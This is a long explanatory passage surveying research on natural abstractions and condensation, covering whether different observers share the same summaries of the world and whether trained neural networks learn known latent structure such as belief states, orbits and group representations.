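A single latent is often not enough to describe what observables have in common. Suppose the party has four guests, two from each of two families. Each invitation also names the family's hotel, which the host chose from two options by tossing a coin for each family. All four invitations give the day, but the day doesn't mediate, because relatives' invitations also name the same hotel. Adding both families' hotels to the latent would fix this, but then nobody could recover the whole latent from one invitation. The four invitations therefore have no exact natural latent.

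Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, from 2025, replaces the single latent with many, each attached to the observables it concerns. Here the day is attached to all four invitations, each hotel to two of them and each colour to one. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) compares this arrangement to notebooks at an information desk. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged for any of them. The aim is to minimise only the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Ordinary data compression would minimise the total text in all the notebooks, but the clerk would usually have to unpack everything to answer any question.

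In the mathematical version, the questions are about the values of observables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and $\Lambda_A$ is the latent attached to the set of observables $A$. The latents attached to an observable must be enough to reconstruct it exactly. The cost of asking about a set of observables $B$ is

$$\chi(B) = \sum_{A\,\cap\,B\,\neq\,\emptyset} H(\Lambda_A\,|\,\Lambda_{\supsetneq A}) \;\ge\; H(X_B)$$

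where $\Lambda_{\supsetneq A}$ stands for the latents attached to larger sets that contain $A$. The clerk always fetches those too, so a notebook on fluid mechanics doesn't have to repeat what is in the notebook on differential equations. The cost can never be less than the entropy of the answers. A perfect condensation is an arrangement that reaches this minimum for every possible $B$.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A coin toss picks the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then equally likely to be "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One arrangement stores each word separately. Another attaches the topic to all three words and stores one more bit for each word. A third attaches the topic only to the last two words, so the first must be stored in full. The table shows how many bits each arrangement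 uses.

| Question | Minimum | Words stored separately | Topic attached to all three | Topic attached to words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Attaching the topic to all three words is the only arrangement that gives a perfect condensation, because with the others the clerk sometimes has to fetch the topic more than once.

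Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observables must correspond. For any set $A$, the latent attached to $A$ and the latents attached to larger sets containing $A$ together determine the matching group in the other condensation. Individual latents can still differ. For example, one person might attach the full word "dog" to the first position, while another attaches only "second word on the list". Each of these determines the other for someone who knows the topic. Both people must attach the topic to all three words.

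Natural latents are a special case of condensations. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* that a natural latent becomes a condensation if one attaches it to all the observables and stores each observable's remaining details separately. Its uniqueness then follows from Eisenstat's theorem. Conversely, an approximate condensation gives a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of observables. This latent can be recovered from the group when any one observable is left out, but not necessarily from a single observable.

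In a perfect condensation, every observable determines all the latents attached to it, which is again a form of redundancy. Gillen and Chiang give an example where this is approximately true, using 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, in two groups of two. A single point gives a fairly good estimate of where its cluster is, so a model with latents for the clusters and groups comes much closer to a perfect condensation than one that generates each point from all the earlier ones.

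When a condensation is imperfect, information can leak into neighbouring latents, and the correspondence becomes looser. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes what should still be true of "almost perfect" condensations. If the latents within each condensation concern clearly different sets of observables, the two condensations' latents should match one to one. Otherwise, a small set of latents in one condensation should determine each latent in the other. For example, two people might each summarise a long random walk by recording its position at a few chosen times and then filling in the gaps. If they choose different times, their records don't match one to one, but a few of one person's records are enough to estimate each of the other's.

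Eisenstat's example of an almost perfect condensation uses many biased dice. Each observation is the total of a few rolls of different dice, and the latents are the dice's biases. Eisenstat calls this example somewhat artificial and wants more realistic ones. Those are harder partly because the latents in a realistic scene often overlap in scale. The position of a tree and the shape of a large branch are different latents, but an observer who sees no part of the branch may not be able to tell the tree's approximate shape.

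Some systems have no good condensation. Suppose the observables are two fair coin tosses and a note saying whether they match. Any two are independent, so they have nothing in common that a latent could store. Storing all three separately takes 3 bits to answer a question about all of them, but the answer has an entropy of only 2 bits because any two determine the third. Condensation doesn't help with the forecasters either. Attaching the first forecast to both observables uses 0.47 bits too many for a question about the second forecast, and keeping the forecasts separate uses 0.53 bits too many for a question about both.

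The correspondence also depends on visitors asking several questions at once. In Kirchner's example, storing the three words separately already minimizes the length of the notebooks fetched for any question about a single word, so a clerk who got only such questions would have no reason to identify the topic. Demski finds it hard to justify the assumption that visitors combine questions, or the rule that the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, except by their results. The theory also ignores how much computation decoding takes, so a notebook that takes a million years to decode counts the same as a readable one of equal length.

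The theory also doesn't include a method for finding a good condensation. The number of sets that a latent could belong to doubles with each additional observable, so checking them all quickly becomes impossible. Kirchner used the cost formula to compare ways of breaking down the internal activity of small language models, but didn't test whether two low-cost arrangements found independently would contain the same concepts.

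## How much does the summary depend on the observer?

The translation theorem applies only to observers who make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observables. Real observers may do neither, and they may also have different senses and goals, or deal with the world at different scales.

### The choice of variables

Suppose the heights of pairs of adult brothers follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Each brother's height gives about 0.21 bits of information about the other's. But the brothers' average height and the difference between their heights are independent, and together they still determine both heights. Describing the brothers this way removes the redundant information without losing anything, as it did for the two particles that were always on the same side. Suitable weighted sums turn any list of jointly normal quantities into an equally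 informative list of independent ones. So if observers could choose their variables freely, no such system would have to contain redundant information.

Wentworth argues that physics mostly determines which variables to use. Influences travel locally, so it makes sense to divide the world into patches of space and time rather than use variables that blend distant patches. For example, if the brothers stand in different rooms, their average height isn't located in either room. Changing the description inside one patch does no harm, because the patch still contains the same information.

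Wojciech Zurek and his collaborators use a similar rule in quantum theory. In their approach, quantum Darwinism, a fact is objective when many separate parts of the environment carry a record of it. Researchers who build on this idea want definitions that stay the same when someone redescribes a single region of space, but not when someone mixes several regions together.

The rule must forbid mixing measurements even from neighbouring patches. If 1,000 thermometers are placed along a metal rod that has the same temperature throughout, every reading gives the temperature, so that information is highly redundant. Someone could instead record the first reading and the 999 differences between neighbours. Each difference involves only two adjacent thermometers, but now just one of the 1,000 numbers gives the temperature. One of Wentworth's critics doubted that the rule could be this strict, since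 physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and their positions relative to it. The theorems take the observables as given, so they remain true either way, but it is less certain that the world, rather than the observer, determines the observables.

### The same information in another form

In a telephone directory with a million names in alphabetical order, you can find a friend's number in about 20 look-ups by repeatedly halving the range. If the entries are sorted by number instead, the search takes half a million look-ups on average, even though both directories contain the same information. A one-way permutation is an extreme case, where recovering the input from the output is practically impossible.

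So when two natural latents determine each other, a translation between them exists, but it may be impossible to carry out in practice. Wentworth agreed with this criticism in 2023 and said it had become his main focus. *Natural Abstractions* mentions one possible fix, a version of information theory that accounts for limits on computation. Some of the existing results might carry over, but others could need important changes.

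Minds also have a practical reason to store knowledge in a form they can use quickly. A mouse, for example, has to work out where a cat is before the cat catches it. But which forms are usable depends on the mind. A computer can easily work with a table of a million numbers that would be useless to a person.

### Senses and goals

In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds are similar, not because of any fact about the world. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and a tarantula won't form the concept of Bulgaria even if it is exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history.

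Harwood's main example is a game on a 6 by 6 grid of squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A scores a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Player B scores a point for every white square on the outer rim and every black square in the inner 4 by 4. Both players see the same board, have the same moves and need short programs. Harwood expects A to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and B to develop "outer rim" and "middle square".

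These concepts are statistically independent. The rim contains the same proportion of the whole board (20 of 36 squares) as of the top half (10 of 18), so knowing that a square is in the top half doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. A perfect board for A earns B 18 points out of 36, the average for a random board. If the programs didn't have to be short, either player could memorise the right colour for each square and use neither pair of concepts.

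Harwood concludes that the hypothesis must be limited to minds with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. With those conditions, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical abstractions. Millidge expects evolution to tune minds to the queries that matter for survival, which also suggests that goals shape concepts.

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that only the shared environment is essential. Different senses delay agreement but don't prevent it. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The defender also said that if minds with different goals failed to converge, this would count as evidence against the hypothesis, provided the goals rewarded general-purpose abilities and the minds had acquired them. A mind can do without natural abstractions by,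 say, simulating every particle, but this takes an enormous amount of computation, and a mind that reasons correctly with little computation has to use them.

The grid game doesn't test this reply, because a player with one fixed goal doesn't need general abilities. If A and B played on the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. In Wentworth's example, the players of a game find out only near the end what counts as winning. Until then, they do best to gather information and resources that would be useful for many possible goals.

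In another exchange, a critic asked Wentworth about an observer who cares only about the position of one marked molecule in a gas. He replied that chaos prevents anyone from predicting its later position better than the bulk quantities allow. That is correct, but the only useful bulk quantity here is the volume of the box, which limits where the molecule can be. The energy and the number of molecules add essentially nothing. This fits the weak claim that all minds draw on the same small pool of information, but it also means that their goals affect which part they use. Wentworth accepted that the pool itself depends on what an observer can measure.

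Harwood also reports Alex Altair's suggestion that small changes in goals may cause only small changes in abstractions, and that very different abstractions may require enormously different goals. This would make the disagreement measurable, but testing it would require measures of similarity between goals and between abstractions.

### What a general-purpose agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that agents with sufficiently broad goals must have a common model. Their environment has finitely many states. The agent sees the current state $s$ and chooses an action $a$, and the next state is $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other and that the agent always acts the same way in the same situation.

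A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the kettle, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its choices alone are enough to estimate every transition probability, with an error of at most

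$$\big|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 30 percent of attempts. A robot can either raise its left arm and try to see the door open at most $k$ times in 20 attempts, or raise its right arm and try to see it open more than $k$ times. It can't influence the door, so it should choose the more likely outcome. For $k=5$, the door opens more than five times with probability 58 percent, so the robot raises its right arm. For $k=6$, the door opens at most six times with probability 61 percent, so it raises its left arm. The robot switches arms at $k=6$, which gives an estimate of six openings in 20 attempts, or 30 percent.

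With a depth of 101 and $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate of a 30 percent probability is off by at most 7 percentage points. But an estimate of a 0.1 percent probability could be off by almost five times that probability, so the agent need not know much about rare events. An agent that cares only about the result of its next action need not know any of the probabilities, and its choices don't narrow down any of them.

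Richens and colleagues also tested agents that broke the theorem's assumptions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but their choices still gave accurate estimates on average, and the average error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

In 2023, *Natural Abstractions* noted that no theorem had yet shown that selection would lead minds to any form of universality. The new theorem comes closer by showing that if two agents meet its conditions in the same environment, the models implicit in their behaviour must agree to within twice the error bound, whatever their architectures.

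But the shared model is not a small summary. For the grid game, it would cover all 69 billion possible boards and need not include the concept "top half". The theorem also takes the list of states as given, so it doesn't help with choosing the variables. And it proves only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan or stores it in a readable form. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many things, and that such a model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. The natural abstraction hypothesis is partly about which aspects a model should keep, which the theorem doesn't address.

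*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and don't see the full state, provided $\delta$ is below one half. Even if every state looks the same to an agent, its choices must reveal the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can act optimally without knowing the hidden world. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that two minds with different senses will share a model if each cares only about what it can sense.

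### Scale

The entropy of a gas depends on how many arrangements of its molecules fit the bulk measurements. Positions and velocities are continuous, so physicists must divide the possibilities into small cells to count them. Some critics argue that classical physics doesn't dictate the size of the cells, and that even the standard example of a natural summary therefore depends on the observer. But halving the size of every cell doubles every count, which adds the same amount to every entropy. The differences in entropy between states, which are what matter in most of thermodynamics, stay the same.

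The choice of bulk quantities depends more on the observer. Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, with a different gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. One chemist can tell the gases apart, but another has no instrument that can. When they remove the partition and the gases mix, the first chemist calculates that the entropy has risen by one bit per molecule, while the second calculates no change. Each correctly predicts everything they can measure. They need different summaries, though they would agree if the second chemist got an instrument that could distinguish the gases, just as instruments let people discover infrared light.

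A broader version of the objection is that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, which don't always join smoothly. When light shines into a cup, a bright curve often appears at the bottom, where many reflected rays crowd together. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness on the curve. Wave optics predicts finite brightness, with fine fringes alongside that get narrower at shorter wavelengths. The fringes follow the curve that ray optics predicts, but rays alone can't explain them. If even these closely related theories need extra concepts where they meet, a mind that deals with the world at one scale may have little use for the concepts of another.

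The hypothesis can allow for some dependence on the observer. Millidge, for example, describes different summaries of a gas for a nearby molecule, a scientist and a distant alien. Some results also hold across different methods of summarising. In a magnet near its critical temperature, physicists can group neighbouring spins into blocks of different sizes and still find the same large-scale behaviour, though grouping distant spins arbitrarily may not give the same result. But if summaries depend on scale, the claim that they are universal applies only to minds that deal with the world at similar scales. AI models trained on human photographs and writing start out with scales similar to ours.

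### Properties of the whole

Redundancy requires that the summary be recoverable from separate parts of a system, but some properties show up only in the whole. Any single atom in a dog could also be part of a cat. In a tiny machine designed atom by atom, the position of each component might be compatible with several states of the machine, so only the full arrangement shows which state it is in. Information that the parts give jointly but not separately is called synergistic.

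Sometimes the solution is to choose different parts. Almost any living cell from a dog contains enough DNA to identify the species. A video shows the whole machine in every frame, so the machine's state can be redundant across time even if it isn't redundant across atoms. For the general concept "dog", the parts may be large groups of dogs, since any thousand dogs give a good idea of what dogs are like. Another proposal is to build concepts in layers, so that "dog" summarises legs, fur and a head, and each of these summarises smaller things.

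Wentworth agrees that the strict condition is wrong for most everyday concepts. He would prefer a condition that lets an observer recognise the dog from most random samples of, say, 2 percent of its atoms. But someone can hide a message so that any 2 percent of the parts reveal it while any smaller sample reveals nothing. Wentworth thought this would require each part to hold an enormous amount of information, so a limit on the size of the parts might rule it out.

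However, the cryptographer Adi Shamir's well-known method of sharing secrets needs only small parts. It takes two points on a slanting line to determine where the line crosses the vertical axis. Shamir's method uses curves with more coefficients and does the arithmetic with remainders, so that too few points give no information. A secret can be split into 1,000 parts of about 10 bits each, so that any 20 reveal it but any 19 reveal nothing. The theory therefore needs some other reason why information about dogs isn't hidden in this way.

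### Do the theorems support the claims?

In 2023, another alignment researcher, who had independently pursued the same idea, reviewed Wentworth's mathematics and concluded that he had oversold it. The review concentrated on a theorem about the resampling process that preserves the hour on the 100 clocks. The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of variables. If someone already knows everything that survives resampling, any particular fact about the system gives them less and less information about variables farther along the sequence. With finitely many variables, the theorem gives no useful limit. The reviewer objected that it therefore couldn't explain anything about windows, because there are only finitely many of them, and found an example in which the finite versions don't approach the infinite one.

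The reviewer still thought the research direction was promising. But they guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would largely determine which ones it used. Wentworth later said that the discussions took place when he was most optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied.

His work on natural latents answers part of this criticism, because the translation theorem has explicit error bounds and works with as few as two observables. The mathematics still doesn't account for how much computation is needed. The objections about variables, goals and scale don't affect the proofs, but they give reasons to doubt that real observers satisfy the assumptions. Synergy also gives reason to doubt that everyday concepts are natural latents.

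### Natural kinds and grue

Philosophers have long argued about whether some categories, known as natural kinds, match real divisions in the world or whether all categories are human conventions. The universality claim resembles the first view but admits more categories. For example, cars would probably count as a natural abstraction, whereas philosophers disagree about whether artefacts can be natural kinds.

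Daniel Dennett defended a position between the two. He held that a pattern is real if using it gives a shorter description of the data than listing every detail. Suppose a row of 1,000 tiles alternates between ten black and ten white, except that ten tiles are the wrong colour. Listing every tile takes 1,000 bits, while giving the pattern and the positions of the ten exceptions takes little more than 100. Another observer might leave out the exceptions, accepting a few mistakes for an even shorter description. Dennett allowed that observers can find different real patterns in the same data, so his account supports the claim that useful summaries exist, but not that they are unique.

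Nelson Goodman's word "grue" shows why uniqueness is hard to establish. An object is grue if it is green and first examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds mined in 2051. The date in the definition of "grue" isn't a reason to reject the word, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

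Natural latents don't solve this puzzle. The translation theorem applies only to people who make the same predictions, which rules out someone who expects the emeralds of 2051 to be blue. Someone who expects them to be green but calls them "bleen" makes the same predictions as the rest of us and differs only in labels, which anyone who knows when an emerald was first examined can translate.

The best reason to prefer "green" to "grue" is again that it takes fewer resources to use. A sensor for green only has to respond to certain wavelengths of light, while a sensor for grue also needs the date and a record of when someone first examined the object. This is a good reason for minds built from ordinary physical parts, but nobody has proved that the same concepts take the fewest resources for all such minds.

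## Do trained networks find the right summary when it is known?

Nobody knows what the right summary of photographs or books is, so it is hard to tell whether a neural network has learned it. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing the program that generates the training data. They can then calculate the right summary and look for it in the network's internal activity. These experiments test whether networks find a small summary that researchers built into the data, but they can't show whether natural data have one.

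### Beliefs about a hidden state

Computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of the study of chaos, defines the ideal summary of a sequence's past, called its causal state. Two pasts have the same causal state if they imply the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal state is therefore enough to answer any question about the probabilities of future sequences, and no smaller summary is enough.

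*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. The machine is a simple hidden Markov model, a system that moves between hidden states and emits visible symbols. Its hidden states are "about to print 0" ($S_0$), "about to print 1" ($S_1$) and "about to print a random digit" ($S_R$).

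An observer who knows the rules but starts watching at a random moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is a 1. A machine in $S_1$ always prints a 1, and a machine in $S_R$ does so half the time, so $S_1$ is twice as likely to have been the starting state. The machine has since moved on, so the observer now gives $S_R$ a probability of 2/3 and $S_0$ a probability of 1/3. In general, the belief $\eta$ changes after each symbol $x$ to

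$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability, from each state, of printing $x$ and moving to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Digits seen | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 67% | 67% |
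| 10 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 01 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

An observer who has seen 10 and one who has seen 01 make the same prediction about the next digit but different predictions about the one after it. A network that merged their two beliefs would predict the next digit equally well but the one after it less well. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the belief mediates between the past and the future. It isn't always a natural latent, because you can't tell from the future digits how uncertain the observer was.

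Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the next symbol of two other processes. One of them, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about which state it is in is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers recorded 64 numbers of internal activity after each symbol and used linear regression to find the weighted sums that best matched the correct beliefs. These sums formed the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the sums to 20 percent of the data and tested them on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

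The other process prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 possible beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between beliefs in the transformer's activity matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no relationship. For distances between next-bit predictions, $R^2$ was only 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later predictions, although the researchers had to combine the activity of all its layers to find them.

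A transformer doesn't have to store beliefs in this convenient form. A hand-built transformer handles the second process perfectly, but its beliefs can't be read out with weighted sums. Training therefore seems to favour the convenient form. But being able to read out a belief doesn't prove that the network uses it, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether it does. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention, which combines information from earlier symbols, makes a transformer's belief updates differ from the ideal.

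### A world made of parts

For board games or natural language, a complete belief would need more numbers than a transformer's activity can hold. One way to shrink it is to keep a separate belief about each part of the world. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five independent hidden processes. At each step the network saw only one of 432 symbols, each representing a different combination of the five outputs. Tracking the processes jointly would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ numbers, but tracking each one separately takes $5 \times 2 = 10$ and loses no information.

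After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activity, whereas joint tracking would have needed 135. The beliefs about different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Larger networks, with room for all 242 numbers, gave similar results.

The researchers then sometimes replaced the symbol with a random one. This links the beliefs about the five processes, because a symbol that looks wrong for one process is probably noise and therefore weaker evidence about the others, so tracking each process separately now loses information. Yet at every noise level, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded later if the noise was strong, but with 20 percent noise they stayed close to that size. Networks with this bias toward small summaries may converge on the same one,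 but finding it inside them is then weaker evidence that the data have an equally small summary.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this work to two agents that influence each other. It also describes an experiment with random walks in which transformers first computed a sufficient statistic and then a prediction. Several versions of the task shared the same intermediate representation, as expected of a summary that serves many purposes.

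All of these processes are far simpler than language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known variable in more realistic data. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions, one for each state of the variable. The states formed a ring, and at each word or word fragment the variable had a 95 percent chance of staying in the same state and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer to predict this text without giving it any information about the variable.

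An ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made could identify the current state 76 percent of the time. A linear read-out from the new transformer did so 58 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. The read-out matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. But a transformer trained on text where the variable jumped to any of the other states reached an $R^2$ of 0.41, so most of the match came from recognising the current state in recent text, and only a little from learning how the states follow one another.

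The ring was better evidence that the transformer had learned this pattern. Jerpelea averaged the activity for each state, using only text from before the first change of state, and tested how well each of the 2,520 ways of arranging eight states in a circle fitted the averages. The true order fitted best, while in the control networks it ranked near the middle. But the circle explained only 38 percent of the variation among the eight averages.

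### Orbits without Newton

A network may contain a summary and still fail to use it on new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how trained networks generalise from a few examples of a new task. They call their test an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others.

In one of their experiments, a walker starts at the first of five positions and at each step moves right, moves left or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position two. The probe assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to each position, trains the network briefly on a few labelled sequences, and records its predictions for others. This is repeated with many random labellings. A network that summarises each sequence by its final position should give the two example sequences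 the same label every time, and should treat sequences that end at different positions differently.

The researchers scored these two abilities separately, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network. On the five-position task, a transformer that predicted legal moves perfectly scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

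On the board game Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The drop in the second score means that learning to predict moves had made the network worse at distinguishing boards in new tasks. The trained networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board was often wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves.

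This experiment measures something different from the one in which a transformer kept distinctions irrelevant to the next bit, so the results need not conflict, though they seem to. Information can be present in a network's activity without guiding what the network learns next. Other researchers had already read the state of the board from the activity of Othello networks.

In the main experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters trained on 10 million simulated solar systems and learned to predict the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine the future orbits. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar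 states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The correct law is $F \propto m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. For a model given the true state, the search found the correct law every time.

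The test may have been partly unfair. The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, but its path barely does, so the orbits contained little information about that mass. This can't fully explain the failure, because the network also predicted forces poorly in our own solar system after training on 1 percent of the true values there. The theorem about general-purpose agents doesn't rule out this failure, since predicting positions is a single narrow goal.

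Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another cause. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear read-out of a coordinate had an $R^2$ of 0.86. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't calculate a force that depends on them.

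Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the networks more robust. Their task was simpler, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given.

| Past positions visible | Read-out of the force ($R^2$) | Read-out of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
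| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions in memory, the network calculated forces, as Newton did. With 100, it fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, and its long-range predictions were more accurate. If the sun's mass and the direction of travel are known, the ellipse and the planet's place on it contain the same information as its position and velocity. Both are ideal summaries of the orbit, and the length of the network's memory determined which was easier to read out. The pendulum videos had the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues didn't run the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether the network that calculated forces would use them in a new task.

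### Members of one family

When several solutions are equally good, separately trained networks may learn different ones. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied this in *A Toy Model of Universality* using group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third. Examples include adding hours on a clock and performing one card shuffle after another.

For addition on a clock with 113 hours, the networks used trigonometry. They placed each number on a circle and scored every possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ by

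$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where $k$ is a frequency. The correct answer always scores 1. With $k=1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. With $k=40$ it scores −0.61, but then an answer that is off by 17 scores 0.99. Adding the scores for several frequencies leaves the correct answer clearly ahead.

The task favours none of the 56 possible frequencies. Multiplying every number by a suitable constant, and keeping only the remainder after division by 113, turns any frequency into any other. The network receives the numbers only as arbitrary labels, so this change leaves its task the same. There is therefore no reason to expect separate networks to learn the same frequencies.

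The 120 ways of rearranging five cards are a better test, because the available solutions differ in more than their labels. Mathematicians can write each rearrangement as a square matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for performing both rearrangements in a row. Apart from a trivial one, there are six basic systems of such matrices, with sizes 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Chughtai and colleagues found that every network they examined used one or more of these systems. But across 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the networks varied in how many systems they used and which ones. They usually learned the simplest system first, but didn't learn the rest strictly in order of size, and none learned the largest.

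The researchers called this evidence for weak universality, the idea that networks share general principles, and against strong universality, the idea that they share the same features and circuits. *Natural Abstractions* also counts it as evidence against strong universality.

Later work showed that the choice was less arbitrary than it looked. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) explained why networks learn one of the two systems of size 4 much more often than the other. A minimal circuit needs 25 neurons for the common system and 100 for the rare one. Ranking the systems by the number of neurons they need, rather than by the size of their matrices, matched how often networks learned them. To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues used it to prove lower limits on the accuracy of 100 trained networks. The proofs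 guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, but many of the rest didn't fit the explanation.

Researchers had also disagreed about how networks solve the clock problem. Some networks seemed to add the angles of the two numbers, and others to average their positions on the circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods carry out the same general procedure, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Like a remainder, each group of neurons narrows down the answer, though only approximately, and together the groups identify it.

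If this is right, the number of frequencies needed should grow only with the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for several network designs. But the simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of the inputs, used every available frequency. The networks therefore use the same general procedure, but the size of their summary depends on their design.

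### How cleanly does training separate concepts?

One network may represent a concept more cleanly than another. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. If it represents shape independently of colour, the change in its activity from a circle to a square will point in the same direction for red objects as for blue ones. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) defines the abstraction score as the cosine of the angle between these two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular.

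What lowers the score is any difference that depends on the combination of shape and colour, such as a feature that only red squares and blue circles have. Let $\nu$ be the strength of such differences divided by the strength of the difference due to shape alone. Yang and colleagues solved the training process exactly for a network with one hidden layer, no nonlinear steps and an output layer that adjusts instantly. The final score is

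$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\,\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\,\nu_y}}$$

where $\nu_x$ describes the inputs and $\nu_y$ the answers that the network learns to give. If $\nu_x = 0.25$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, the inputs have a score of 0.60, the answers have a score of 0.92, and the network ends at 0.82. With six hidden layers it would end at 0.90. The score is perfect if either $\nu$ is zero, as when the network only has to name the shape and the colour separately.

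The score can also rise above its final value during training. When the network's initial weights are very small, the score comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling. Two networks trained on the same data for the same time could therefore differ in how clearly they represent shape. How natural a concept looks inside a network depends on the task and the training as well as on the world.

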